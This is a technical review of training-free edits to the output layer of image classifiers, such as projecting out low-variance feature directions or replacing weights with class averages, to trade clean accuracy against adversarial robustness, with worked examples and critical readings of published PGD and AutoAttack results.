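# Training-free weight edits to classifier layers for trading accuracy against adversarial robustness

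## What adversarial robustness is and what counts as a training-free edit

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A small, deliberate change to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make most classifiers answer wrongly. A classifier that withstands these changes is called adversarially robust. The usual way to make a classifier robust is to train it on pictures altered in this way, which takes data and a lot of computing. A training-free weight edit instead changes the classifier's existing weights by direct calculation. It is meant for someone who has a finished classifier, perhaps a downloaded one, but lacks the resources to train it, and who wants to adjust how much accuracy on ordinary pictures to give up for more resistance to manipulated ones.

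Training a robust model can take a great deal of data, which a user of training-free edits hopes to avoid. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Feature Inference* that the leading robust models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes, used one million to 100 million synthetic images on top of the 50,000 real ones.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

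An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change r that would give the image x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less damage. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left a classifier 51% accurate, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks trained separately on different data.

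The perturbation budget ε puts a number on "slightly". It is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget may spread the change over the whole picture or concentrate it in a few pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted budgets that were already customary: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

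These budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Robust accuracy is accordingly lower under the ℓ∞ budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the robust CIFAR-10 models on the public RobustBench leaderboard average 53.44% robust accuracy on the ℓ∞ track and 76.36% on the ℓ2 track.

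Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right when the attacker can use any perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of realistic size; as Croce and colleagues point out, the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead report the share of inputs on which a particular attack failed. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have succeeded, and a weak attack makes any model look good. In the usual white-box setting, the attacker knows the entire network, including any edited weights.

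### PGD and AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search for an adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point inside the budget and repeat the step

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ).

L is the loss, which measures how badly the network with weights θ does on the correct label y. Its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to make the answer worse. The attacker moves each value by α in that direction, and the projection Π brings the result back inside the budget. Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, the robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy (the share of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly) of 87.3%. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack,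 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss that most attackers maximise. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. An output-layer edit that multiplies all the class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any decision. On one CIFAR-10 defence, a cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.67%, while a fuller set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The general name for this problem is gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker although the adversarial examples still exist.

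AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built so that evaluators would have no parameters to tune, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Square Attack uses random search and needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Across 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight.

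AutoAttack's inventors call it a minimal test, which seems right. One model's robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack thirty times. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack as its common test but also accepts adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. To qualify for the leaderboard, a model must have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at inference. Changing the weights in a network's last layer normally preserves these properties, so there is little reason to test an edit with anything weaker than AutoAttack.

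### Adversarial training as the point of comparison

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on unmodified inputs. The result is what this literature calls a standard model. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights with a low average *worst-case* loss:

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which represents the attack. The outer minimization trains the network, and each weight update uses new adversarial examples generated against the current network. This takes a lot of computation because every update requires several attack steps first. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes one of the less computationally intensive variants, "free" adversarial training, which replays each batch several times and uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and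 the perturbation.

On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a standard model has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, an adversarially trained and much bigger network, has 93.68% and 73.71%. Most robust models lose more than this 1.1 points of clean accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, the average loss against matched architectures is 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on dataset and norm.

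Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) express robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error is the share it gets right but that lies within ε of a decision boundary. For the standard model above, natural error is 5.22% and boundary error is 94.78%. An edit improves robust accuracy when boundary error falls by more than natural error rises.

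They also construct an example in which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Points lie on a line, and the class alternates between successive intervals of length ε. The perfect classifier makes no errors on unperturbed points, but an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer. Such a constant classifier gets 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, so a gain from zero to a few per cent is weak evidence for any method.

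Their training method, TRADES, has a parameter that sets the balance between the two errors. Changing the balance requires another training run. An edit would let the user choose the balance after training.

### The output layer and the distance between classes

Most image classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor, which is everything before the last layer, turns an input x into a list of numbers called the feature vector φ(x). The output layer then computes one score per class, the logits Wφ(x) + b, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Each class c has its own row w_c of the weight matrix W and its own bias b_c.

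Because the output layer is linear, distances to its boundaries have an exact formula. Classes c and j tie on a flat surface in feature space. Moving the features by a vector η changes the gap between the two logits by (w_c − w_j)·η, and the quickest way to close the gap is to move straight along the weight difference. The distance from φ(x) to the boundary is therefore

((w_c − w_j)·φ(x) + b_c − b_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖,

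as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, also write it. The smallest of these distances over all rival classes j is the feature-space margin. Multiplying W and b by ten makes every logit gap ten times larger and leaves the margin where it was.

A toy example shows how an edit might work. In a network with two features and equal biases, the weights of two classes differ by (3, 4). An image with φ(x) = (3, 0.25) has a logit gap of 10, and since the weight difference has length 5, the image's distance to the boundary is 2. Setting the second entry of the weight difference to zero reduces the gap to 9 and the length to 3, so the distance grows to 3. But for another image, with φ(x) = (−1, 3), the edit changes the gap from 9 to −3, so the classifier now gets that image wrong.

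The attacker, however, changes pixels rather than features. If the feature extractor stretches distances by at most a factor L, its Lipschitz constant, then no perturbation smaller than the feature-space margin divided by L can change the predicted class. Editing W and b does not change L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, derives guarantees of this type from the logit gap and the Lipschitz constant. The guarantee requires a bound on L, because an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the input into an arbitrarily large change in the features, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) stresses.

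In practice, logit gaps and distances in input space can still be correlated. Ngnawé and colleagues compared logit gaps with estimated input distances for a range of robustly trained models and found rank correlations of up to 0.86, with two clear exceptions on CIFAR-10. They caution that input distances may mean little for a model with zero robust accuracy, so their results may not apply to the standard models that many users will edit.

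### What counts as training-free

A training-free edit changes a trained network's weights using a formula, statistics or a solver instead of gradient training. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer's weights that alters an output. Singh and colleagues use statistics on how the features of the training images vary together. They rank the directions of variation by a robustness score and project the output weights onto the best-ranked ones. In a solver-based edit, an optimisation program finds weights that meet set requirements, such as giving certain images their correct labels.

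The definition allows some things that sound like training. Someone editing the weights may try several values of a setting and keep the best, or use gradients with respect to the *input* to make adversarial examples that guide the edit. A training-free edit may also need data. Feature statistics require images, so a user who has only the weights has fewer options than one who kept part of the training set.

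Fine-tuning is not a training-free edit, and neither is adding adapters, which are small trainable modules, to a frozen network. A post-processing step can also involve training. For example, Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021), in *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*, apply full adversarial training to architectures that an automated search has already chosen. *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (2020) targets the same matrix W that a training-free edit to the classifier would change, but it uses a penalty during training.

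Retraining the output layer is a borderline case. Fitting a new linear classifier to frozen features can have a single best solution, which a solver could find. The definition excludes retraining, partly by convention, because it fits new weights by minimising a training loss. It is still a useful comparison, since an edit that does worse than a retrained layer on the same features has not made full use of them. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reinitialised and retrained only the last layers of adversarially trained networks, and the networks kept their robustness.

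### Why editors start at the output

The first reason to edit the last layer is that the logits are linear in its weights. Adding ΔW to W changes the logits by exactly ΔW·φ(x) for every input, whereas a change to an early layer passes through dozens of nonlinear steps, so its effect is hard to predict. Linearity also makes closed formulas and efficient solvers possible.

The output layer's weight matrix is also small, at least when there are few classes. In WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 architecture, it holds 6,400 of the network's roughly 36 million weights. In ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, it holds about two million, or 8% of the total.

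An editor can compute the features once and store them, which takes roughly 130 megabytes for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Testing the clean accuracy of a candidate W on these features then takes one matrix multiplication. But to test robust accuracy, the editor has to rerun the attack for every candidate, because the attacker responds to the new weights.

Finally, the edited network needs no more computation to run than the original, because it has the same number of parameters and performs the same operations. Singh and colleagues contrast this with defences that adapt the input or the model to each new image, which multiply the computation needed for inference by at least two and in one case by 500.

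These reasons concern convenience, not whether the output layer is the right place to intervene. Researchers disagree about where the weakness lies. The output layer is a linear classifier, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers are vulnerable too. But if the feature extractor turns a small change in the pixels into a large one in φ(x), there may be no W that helps.

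## Removing fragile feature directions from the output layer

Some features may be much easier to disturb than others relative to their usefulness, in which case editing the output layer to ignore them could improve robustness. This idea assumes that ordinary training, which penalises only mistakes on unmodified images, tends to give a large weight to features that hardly vary between images but carry a little information about the class. A small disturbance to such a feature then changes the class scores a lot. Deleting the feature should reduce clean accuracy only slightly and remove an easy target for attackers.

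### A two-feature example

Suppose two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and a classifier uses two independent, normally distributed features. Feature 1 has mean 2y and standard deviation 1. Feature 2 has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.2. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features.

For features like these, the most accurate weights are proportional to each feature's mean divided by its variance. That gives 2/1 = 2 for feature 1 and 0.2/0.04 = 5 for feature 2. Feature 2 gets the larger weight because its values are so small, even though it separates the classes only half as well (its class means lie one standard deviation from zero, compared with two for feature 1).

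With weights (2, 5), the total for an image of class +1 averages 5 with a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, so it has the right sign 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.5 can lower the total by 0.5 × (2 + 5) = 3.5, and 2.5 of that comes through feature 2. The average then falls to 1.5 and accuracy to 74.9%.

If the editor multiplies the second weight by a number m between 0 and 1, the total averages 4 + m, its standard deviation is √(4 + m²), and the attack subtracts 1 + 2.5m.

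| m | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | 98.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.75 | (2, 3.75) | 98.7% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | (2, 2.5) | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| 0.25 | (2, 1.25) | 98.3% | 90.4% |
| 0 | (2, 0) | 97.7% | 93.3% |

So m controls the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. Halving the weight lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by about 11 points. This happens because the original weights maximize clean accuracy, and small changes near a maximum have almost no effect on it, while the damage an attacker can do falls in direct proportion to the weight.

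The best value of m depends on how far the attacker can shift the features. Against shifts of up to 0.1, accuracy is highest at m ≈ 0.53. Once the attacker can shift feature 2 by 0.2, which is enough to cancel its class mean, accuracy is highest when the classifier ignores that feature. At a shift of 2, the attacker can also cancel feature 1, the useful feature, and no value of m gives more than 50% accuracy.

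### Directions in which the data barely vary

In the extreme case, the data has no variance along a direction, and removing that direction does not reduce clean accuracy. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose every image x lies in a subspace, and let Q be the projection onto it. Replacing the weights w with Qw leaves every clean score unchanged, because Qx = x. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can lower a score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so robust accuracy cannot fall as long as the projection does not increase this sum.

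The theorem requires that the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the length of the weight vector w, not rise. A projection never makes w longer, but it can spread one large weight over many pixels, which helps an ℓ∞ attacker. Against an ℓ2 attacker, only the length matters, so the projection is always safe.

Real images vary at least slightly in every direction. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) tested how much harm weights on low-variance directions can do by adding them to a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They took the direction u with the least variance in the training images and replaced the weight vector w with w + ku, for values of k up to 100. The error rate stayed at 2.0% throughout. The scores of ordinary images hardly changed, but the weight vector grew longer, so the images were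 closer to the decision boundary and a smaller perturbation could change the classifier's answer.

They did the same to the first layer of a four-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers. They edited the layer's 512 × 3,072 weight matrix to connect the 32 lowest-variance directions of the images to the 32 highest-variance directions of the layer's output. Test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median ℓ2 length of an adversarial perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of 22.

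Weight on low-variance directions is therefore enough to make a network fragile, and clean accuracy may not drop as a result. Tanay and colleagues have some evidence that training can put weight there. They took faint patterns from the lowest-variance directions in CIFAR-10, which together account for 0.5% of the variance, added them to some training images and gave those images a fixed wrong label. Convolutional networks learned to respond to the pattern even when only 0.1% of the training images contained it. However, the pattern perfectly predicted the label, which natural low-variance features seldom do.

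They also found that adding the vulnerability was most effective in early layers, because small changes to an image tend not to reach the low-variance directions of later feature spaces. This is less encouraging for editing the output layer, since removing a direction that an attacker cannot reach does not improve robustness.

### How Robust Feature Inference works

Robust Feature Inference, the method of Singh and colleagues, applies the idea to the features just before the output layer. It has five steps.

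1. Pass the training images through the feature extractor and average φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over them. This gives the feature covariance Σ, a square matrix with one row and one column per feature.
2. Decompose Σ into its eigenvectors u_i, which are perpendicular directions of length 1, and their eigenvalues λ_i. Each λ_i is the mean square of the features along u_i.
3. For each class c, give every direction the score s_c(u_i) = λ_i(w_c·u_i)².
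4. Keep the K directions with the highest scores for each class. Pool the choices of all the classes and make them the columns of a matrix Ũ.
5. Replace the output weights W with W' = WŨŨᵀ.

The matrix ŨŨᵀ is a projection that keeps a vector's components along the chosen directions and sets the others to zero. Projecting the features φ(x) of each new image and then applying the old weights W gives the same result as applying the edited weights WŨŨᵀ to the original features. The user can therefore compute WŨŨᵀ once and use it in place of W.

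For any class c, the directions' scores add up to the mean square of the class score w_c·φ(x) over the training images, so each is one direction's contribution to that mean square. A direction has a high score when both the features and w_c have large components along it.

Singh and colleagues compute Σ without subtracting the mean, so it is not quite a covariance, despite its name. As a result, a direction in which all images have the same large value gets a large λ_i, even though it does not help distinguish the classes.

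In the two-feature example, Σ has rows (5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.08). Its eigenvectors are close to the original features: u_1 = (0.997, 0.081) with eigenvalue 5.03, and u_2 = (−0.081, 0.997) with eigenvalue 0.048. The weights (2, 5) point mostly along u_2, but u_1 has the higher score, 28.9 against 1.1, because its eigenvalue is much larger. With K = 1 the method keeps only u_1, which changes the weights to (2.39, 0.19). This gives 97.8% clean accuracy and 93.0% accuracy under attack, almost the same as deleting feature 2 by hand.

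K controls how much the edit removes. With C classes, the pooled set holds between K and CK directions, depending on how much the directions selected for different classes overlap. Shrinking the rejected directions instead of deleting them could give finer control, using W(ŨŨᵀ + m(I − ŨŨᵀ)), where I is the identity matrix and m is the same parameter as before. Singh and colleagues always delete them, which corresponds to m = 0.

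They recommend setting K to the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues drop sharply after the tenth, and K = 10 gave the best robust accuracy for all four of their adversarially trained ResNet-18 models. They also cite neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to cluster around their mean late in training, which would leave only about as many distinct feature vectors as classes.

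### What the theorem establishes

Singh and colleagues derive their score from a lower bound on robustness. They treat classification as regression: each image has a numerical target y_c for every class, equal to w_c·φ(x) plus independent noise with mean zero and variance at most σ². They assume that the feature extractor has a Lipschitz constant L and that the attacker can change the image by at most Δ in the ℓ2 norm. They then consider linear transformations Mφ(x) of the features. The robustness of such a transformation for class c is the lowest value of y_c(w_c·Mφ(x)) that the attacker can bring about, averaged over images. The theorem is that this is at least

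w_cᵀΣMw_c − LΔ ‖M‖ ‖w_c‖ √(σ² + w_cᵀΣw_c),

where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. The first term is the average agreement between the class score and its target on unmodified images. The second is a limit on how much the attacker can take away.

Every projection has ‖M‖ = 1, so the second term is the same whichever directions the editor keeps. If the editor keeps K eigenvectors of Σ, the first term is the sum of their scores, so the best K directions are those with the highest scores.

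This shows which K directions to keep, but gives no reason to delete any. No score is negative, so the bound keeps rising as K grows and is highest when the editor keeps every direction. The bound accounts for the attacker's power over the features only through L, a single constant for the whole extractor, and λ_i(w_c·u_i)² does not measure how far an attack can move the features along u_i. In effect, the method deletes the directions that contribute least, on the expectation that they are also fragile. Singh and colleagues prove that the same ranking orders the directions by how informative they are.

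The theorem also leads to a more general method that uses a separate projection for each class and isn't restricted to the eigenvectors of Σ. This method can achieve a higher bound than the original weights, but it needs an extra eigendecomposition for every class. The experiments use the algorithm that requires less computation.

A second result is that gradient descent learns directions with large eigenvalues first when it fits a linear regression to fixed features. Starting from zero with step size η, it has learned a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t of the final weight along u_i after t steps. In the two-feature example with η = 0.1, it learns 99.9% of the final weight along u_1 in ten steps, but only 5% along u_2. Deleting low-variance directions from a trained model is therefore a little like stopping its training early. Singh and colleagues do not extend this result to networks whose features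 change during training.

### Results on standard and adversarially trained models

The main experiments use ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with K = 10. The attack is PGD, with 40 steps at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 100 steps at 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and it targets the edited weights. Each cell gives percentage accuracy before and after the edit.

| Base model | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
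|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28 → 88.53 | 1.02 → 4.35 | 0.39 → 9.73 |
| Ordinary training on "robust" images | 78.69 → 78.75 | 1.30 → 7.01 | 9.63 → 11.00 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 83.53 → 83.22 | 42.20 → 43.29 | 54.61 → 55.03 |
| Adversarial training, blended images | 91.86 → 91.26 | 44.76 → 46.95 | 62.53 → 64.31 |
| Adversarial training, Carlini–Wagner loss | 85.16 → 84.91 | 40.12 → 42.33 | 55.18 → 56.68 |
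| TRADES | 81.22 → 80.68 | 51.93 → 53.50 | 59.87 → 61.27 |

The "robust" images are a version of CIFAR-10 rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to.

The edit is not worthwhile for the standard model. It lowers clean accuracy by 6.75 points, and the edited model's accuracy under attack is still below the 10% of a constant classifier in both norms. The ℓ∞ result also depends on the attack's step size. PGD left the edited model at 4.35%, but at 9.73% with a smaller step size. The lower figure is the better estimate, and AutoAttack, which Singh and colleagues did not use on this model, could lower it further.

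The size of the drop in clean accuracy is surprising given their argument from neural collapse. If the features of each class had gathered at a single point, ten directions would have been enough to hold all the class means, and deleting the rest would hardly have changed the predictions.

Adversarially trained models lose much less clean accuracy, between 0.25 and 0.6 points, and gain 1.1 to 2.2 points of robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm. The pattern is similar on other datasets. For a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 20.08% to 20.91%, while clean accuracy fell from 55.30% to 55.27%. For a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 33.38% to 33.50%. Singh and colleagues computed Σ for Tiny ImageNet from only 100 training images per class, so the method may not need a full training set. They also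 report gains of 4 to 9 points for CIFAR-10 models whose scores they first rescaled, but rescaling alone can interfere with the attack.

One of Singh and colleagues' checks casts doubt on some of the unedited models' reported accuracy under attack. They attacked these models with adversarial examples made for the edited ones. Accuracy should fall less than under a direct attack, because the examples target different weights. For the model trained with the Carlini–Wagner loss, it instead fell to 3.92%, compared with about 40% under the direct attack. The direct attack had evidently missed most of the adversarial examples, and it may have missed many on the edited model too. Singh and colleagues take the result as a sign that the edited models produce stronger attacks. The TRADES model's gain of 1.6 points is the most believable, because its accuracies under the two attacks are within 0.3 points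 of each other.

The AutoAttack results cover eight models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255 and K equal to the number of classes. The last column gives each edited model's accuracy under whichever of AutoAttack's four component attacks lowered it most.

| Base model | Clean | AutoAttack | Strongest single attack, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled images | 89.69 → 89.60 | 59.53 → 60.72 | 60.21 |
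| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.03 → 87.01 | 49.25 → 50.75 | 51.28 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.34 → 85.30 | 53.42 → 54.64 | 51.19 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, generated images | 92.44 → 92.33 | 67.31 → 67.29 | 67.82 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.66 → 63.01 | 31.08 → 31.29 | 31.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.45 → 65.41 | 27.67 → 27.80 | 28.10 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 53.83 → 53.70 | 18.95 → 19.23 | 18.13 |
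| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, generated images | 72.58 → 72.55 | 38.83 → 39.10 | 39.68 |

Since AutoAttack combines all four attacks, its figure cannot be higher than the one in the last column, yet in three rows it is. For the first model the true gain is at most 0.7 points rather than 1.2, and for the PreActResNet-18 the edit seems to have reduced robust accuracy. Of the five consistent rows, one shows a gain of 1.5 points and the others show changes between −0.02 and +0.27. The strongest model gained nothing. Singh and colleagues find slightly better results by searching for the best K, such as 67.50% for that model at K = 20, but such a search favours the edited model.

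Their ImageNet results come from a variant that recomputes the projection from the test images, so it is not a fixed weight edit. The gains are 0.2 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack's four component attacks, each taken separately.

Applying the projection to the last layer of the PGD-trained ResNet-18 raised its robust accuracy from 42.20% to 43.29%, but applying it one layer earlier lowered robust accuracy to 36.06%. Removing directions after training also worked slightly better than adversarially training a network with only ten features before its output. The ten-feature network reached 42.43% robust accuracy, while a network with 512 features rose from 42.73% to 43.53% after the edit. This difference of about one point is weak evidence because it comes from a single training run of each network.

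### Using only the weights or only the features

The score in Robust Feature Inference combines the weight matrix W with feature statistics, so computing it requires some images. Without images, one could edit W using only its singular value decomposition, which splits W into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly W amplifies it. Truncation sets the smallest singular values to zero, and clipping lowers any above a chosen limit to that limit.

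Truncating or clipping the singular values of W is of little use in an output layer, which has few of them. In the two-feature example, the weights of the two classes point in exactly opposite directions, so W has only one nonzero singular value. Truncating it would set every weight to zero. Clipping it would shrink both weights by the same factor, which would change no decision and preserve the 2-to-5 ratio that makes the classifier fragile. A ten-class output layer has at most ten nonzero singular values, whether there are 512 features or 2,048, and truncating W mostly discards distinctions between classes. The singular values also don't show which features vary little in the data.

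Clipping is better justified when applied across a whole network, because the product of the layers' largest singular values limits the network's Lipschitz constant. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) gives an efficient procedure. To reduce a fully connected layer's largest singular value σ₁ to a limit c, it subtracts (σ₁ − c)u₁v₁ᵀ from the weights, where u₁ and v₁ are the matching output and input directions. It repeats this exact step until no singular value exceeds c. The subtraction requires no training, but the paper's robustness experiments apply it every 100 training steps so the network can adapt.

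Clipping improved robustness only slightly. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with clipping had 95.28% clean accuracy and 24.48% under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 94.77% and 22.15% without it. The attack was mild, since even the unclipped network kept 22.15% accuracy. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute the small effect to batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each convolutional layer and can undo the clipping. Without the batch normalisation layers, the clipped network had 92.08% clean accuracy and 41.37% under attack. An output layer has no batch normalisation after it, so clipping there would not be undone this way, but it would leave the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant unchanged.

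The opposite approach uses the features and ignores the weights. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, 2026) cut the features of 22 language models to their 64 strongest singular directions. They studied changes in the type of data rather than deliberate attacks. The truncation narrowed the accuracy drop on unfamiliar data by 24%, and the models kept 87.5% of their accuracy on familiar data. The drop tended to grow as they kept more directions, which fits the view that weak directions are less dependable. But a model that does worse on familiar data has less accuracy to lose, so part of the narrowing may not reflect better performance on unfamiliar data.

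### The objection that accuracy and vulnerability share directions

The case for deleting fragile directions depends on being able to separate the directions an attacker uses from those the classifier needs. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that these are the same directions. They studied directions in image space rather than in the features before the output layer, and they used networks with standard training.

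For each class, researchers moved images to the nearest point on the class's decision boundary and measured how sharply the boundary curves there in each direction. They then ranked the directions by their average curvature over many images. The networks often kept most of their accuracy when images were projected onto relatively few of the most curved directions, while the flattest directions were nearly useless for classification. Adversarial perturbations from several standard attacks also lay mainly in the highly curved directions. An attack confined to directions the classifier did not use needed much larger perturbations.

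Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing the directions an attacker uses must reduce accuracy, and that the network will stay vulnerable along whatever directions it continues to use. They tested this on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by shrinking ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again before classification, which removes fine detail. The attack was DeepFool, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the network's answer. Shrinking the images from 227 to 100 pixels a side reduced accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations made for the original network now changed the answer for only 41.65% of images, down from 100%. But the same perturbations changed 74.80% of answers when made five times larger, and 88.30% when made ten times larger, with a length still only about 1.5% of the image's. They also report that an attack designed for the modified network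 was as effective as before.

The results for the standard ResNet-18 agree with both conclusions. Projection lowered its clean accuracy by 6.75 points, about two points for every point of ℓ∞ robustness gained. PGD still changed the prediction for about 95% of the images that the edited network classified correctly, and it did so through the directions that the method had ranked most robust.

Jetley and colleagues expect any gain in robustness to come with a corresponding loss of accuracy, but this objection fits adversarially trained networks less well. These networks gained between three and nine points of ℓ∞ robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy they lost. The network trained on "robust" images lost no clean accuracy. The two-feature example shows how this can happen. Both features contribute to accuracy and both can be attacked, but the fragile feature accounts for a fifth of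 the average score and five sevenths of the damage from an attack. Editing the weights can exploit this difference even if no direction is purely good or purely bad.

In the adversarially trained networks, though, the gain is small in absolute terms. Their training has already penalised fragile directions, so there is little left for the edit to remove. The standard network presumably had far more of them, but removing them left it almost as easy to fool, which suggests that an attacker can also change its strong features substantially.

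## Replacing the output weights with class averages

Robust Feature Inference removes only part of the learned output weights. A more drastic edit replaces them all with weights computed from the data. It averages the feature vectors φ(x) of each class's training images to get one vector μ_c per class, and the network then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average.

The argument for this edit is that the learned layer is itself too sensitive. Training makes it respond to slight differences in the features because these help to tell similar classes apart, but an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that distances to class centres change less under attack but are somewhat worse at telling classes apart.

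### Why the nearest-average rule is a weight edit

Classifying by distance looks like a different kind of output layer, but it isn't. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, a method for recognising new classes from a handful of examples, expand the squared distance:

−‖φ(x) − μ_c‖² = −‖φ(x)‖² + 2μ_c·φ(x) − ‖μ_c‖².

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. The other two terms form a linear layer with weights 2μ_c and bias −‖μ_c‖². Without any training, the editor computes each average μ_c from a running sum and count in one pass over labelled images, then overwrites W and b.

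The boundary between two classes now consists of the points equally far from both averages. If φ(x) lies at distance d_c from its own class average and d_j from a rival's, its distance to the boundary is

(d_j² − d_c²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_j‖).

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* uses a simpler lower bound, ½(d_j − d_c), which holds because d_c + d_j is at least the distance between the two averages. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives algorithms for computing the exact smallest perturbation that changes such a classifier's prediction. For a deep network, though, these distances are in feature space rather than pixel space.

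In the two-feature example from the previous section, the class averages are (2, 0.2) and (−2, −0.2), so the edit replaces the learned weights (2, 5) with weights proportional to (2, 0.2). The nearest-average rule uses each feature's mean without dividing it by the variance. Clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 97.8%, and accuracy under attack rises from 74.9% to 92.9%. Deleting the fragile feature gave almost the same results.

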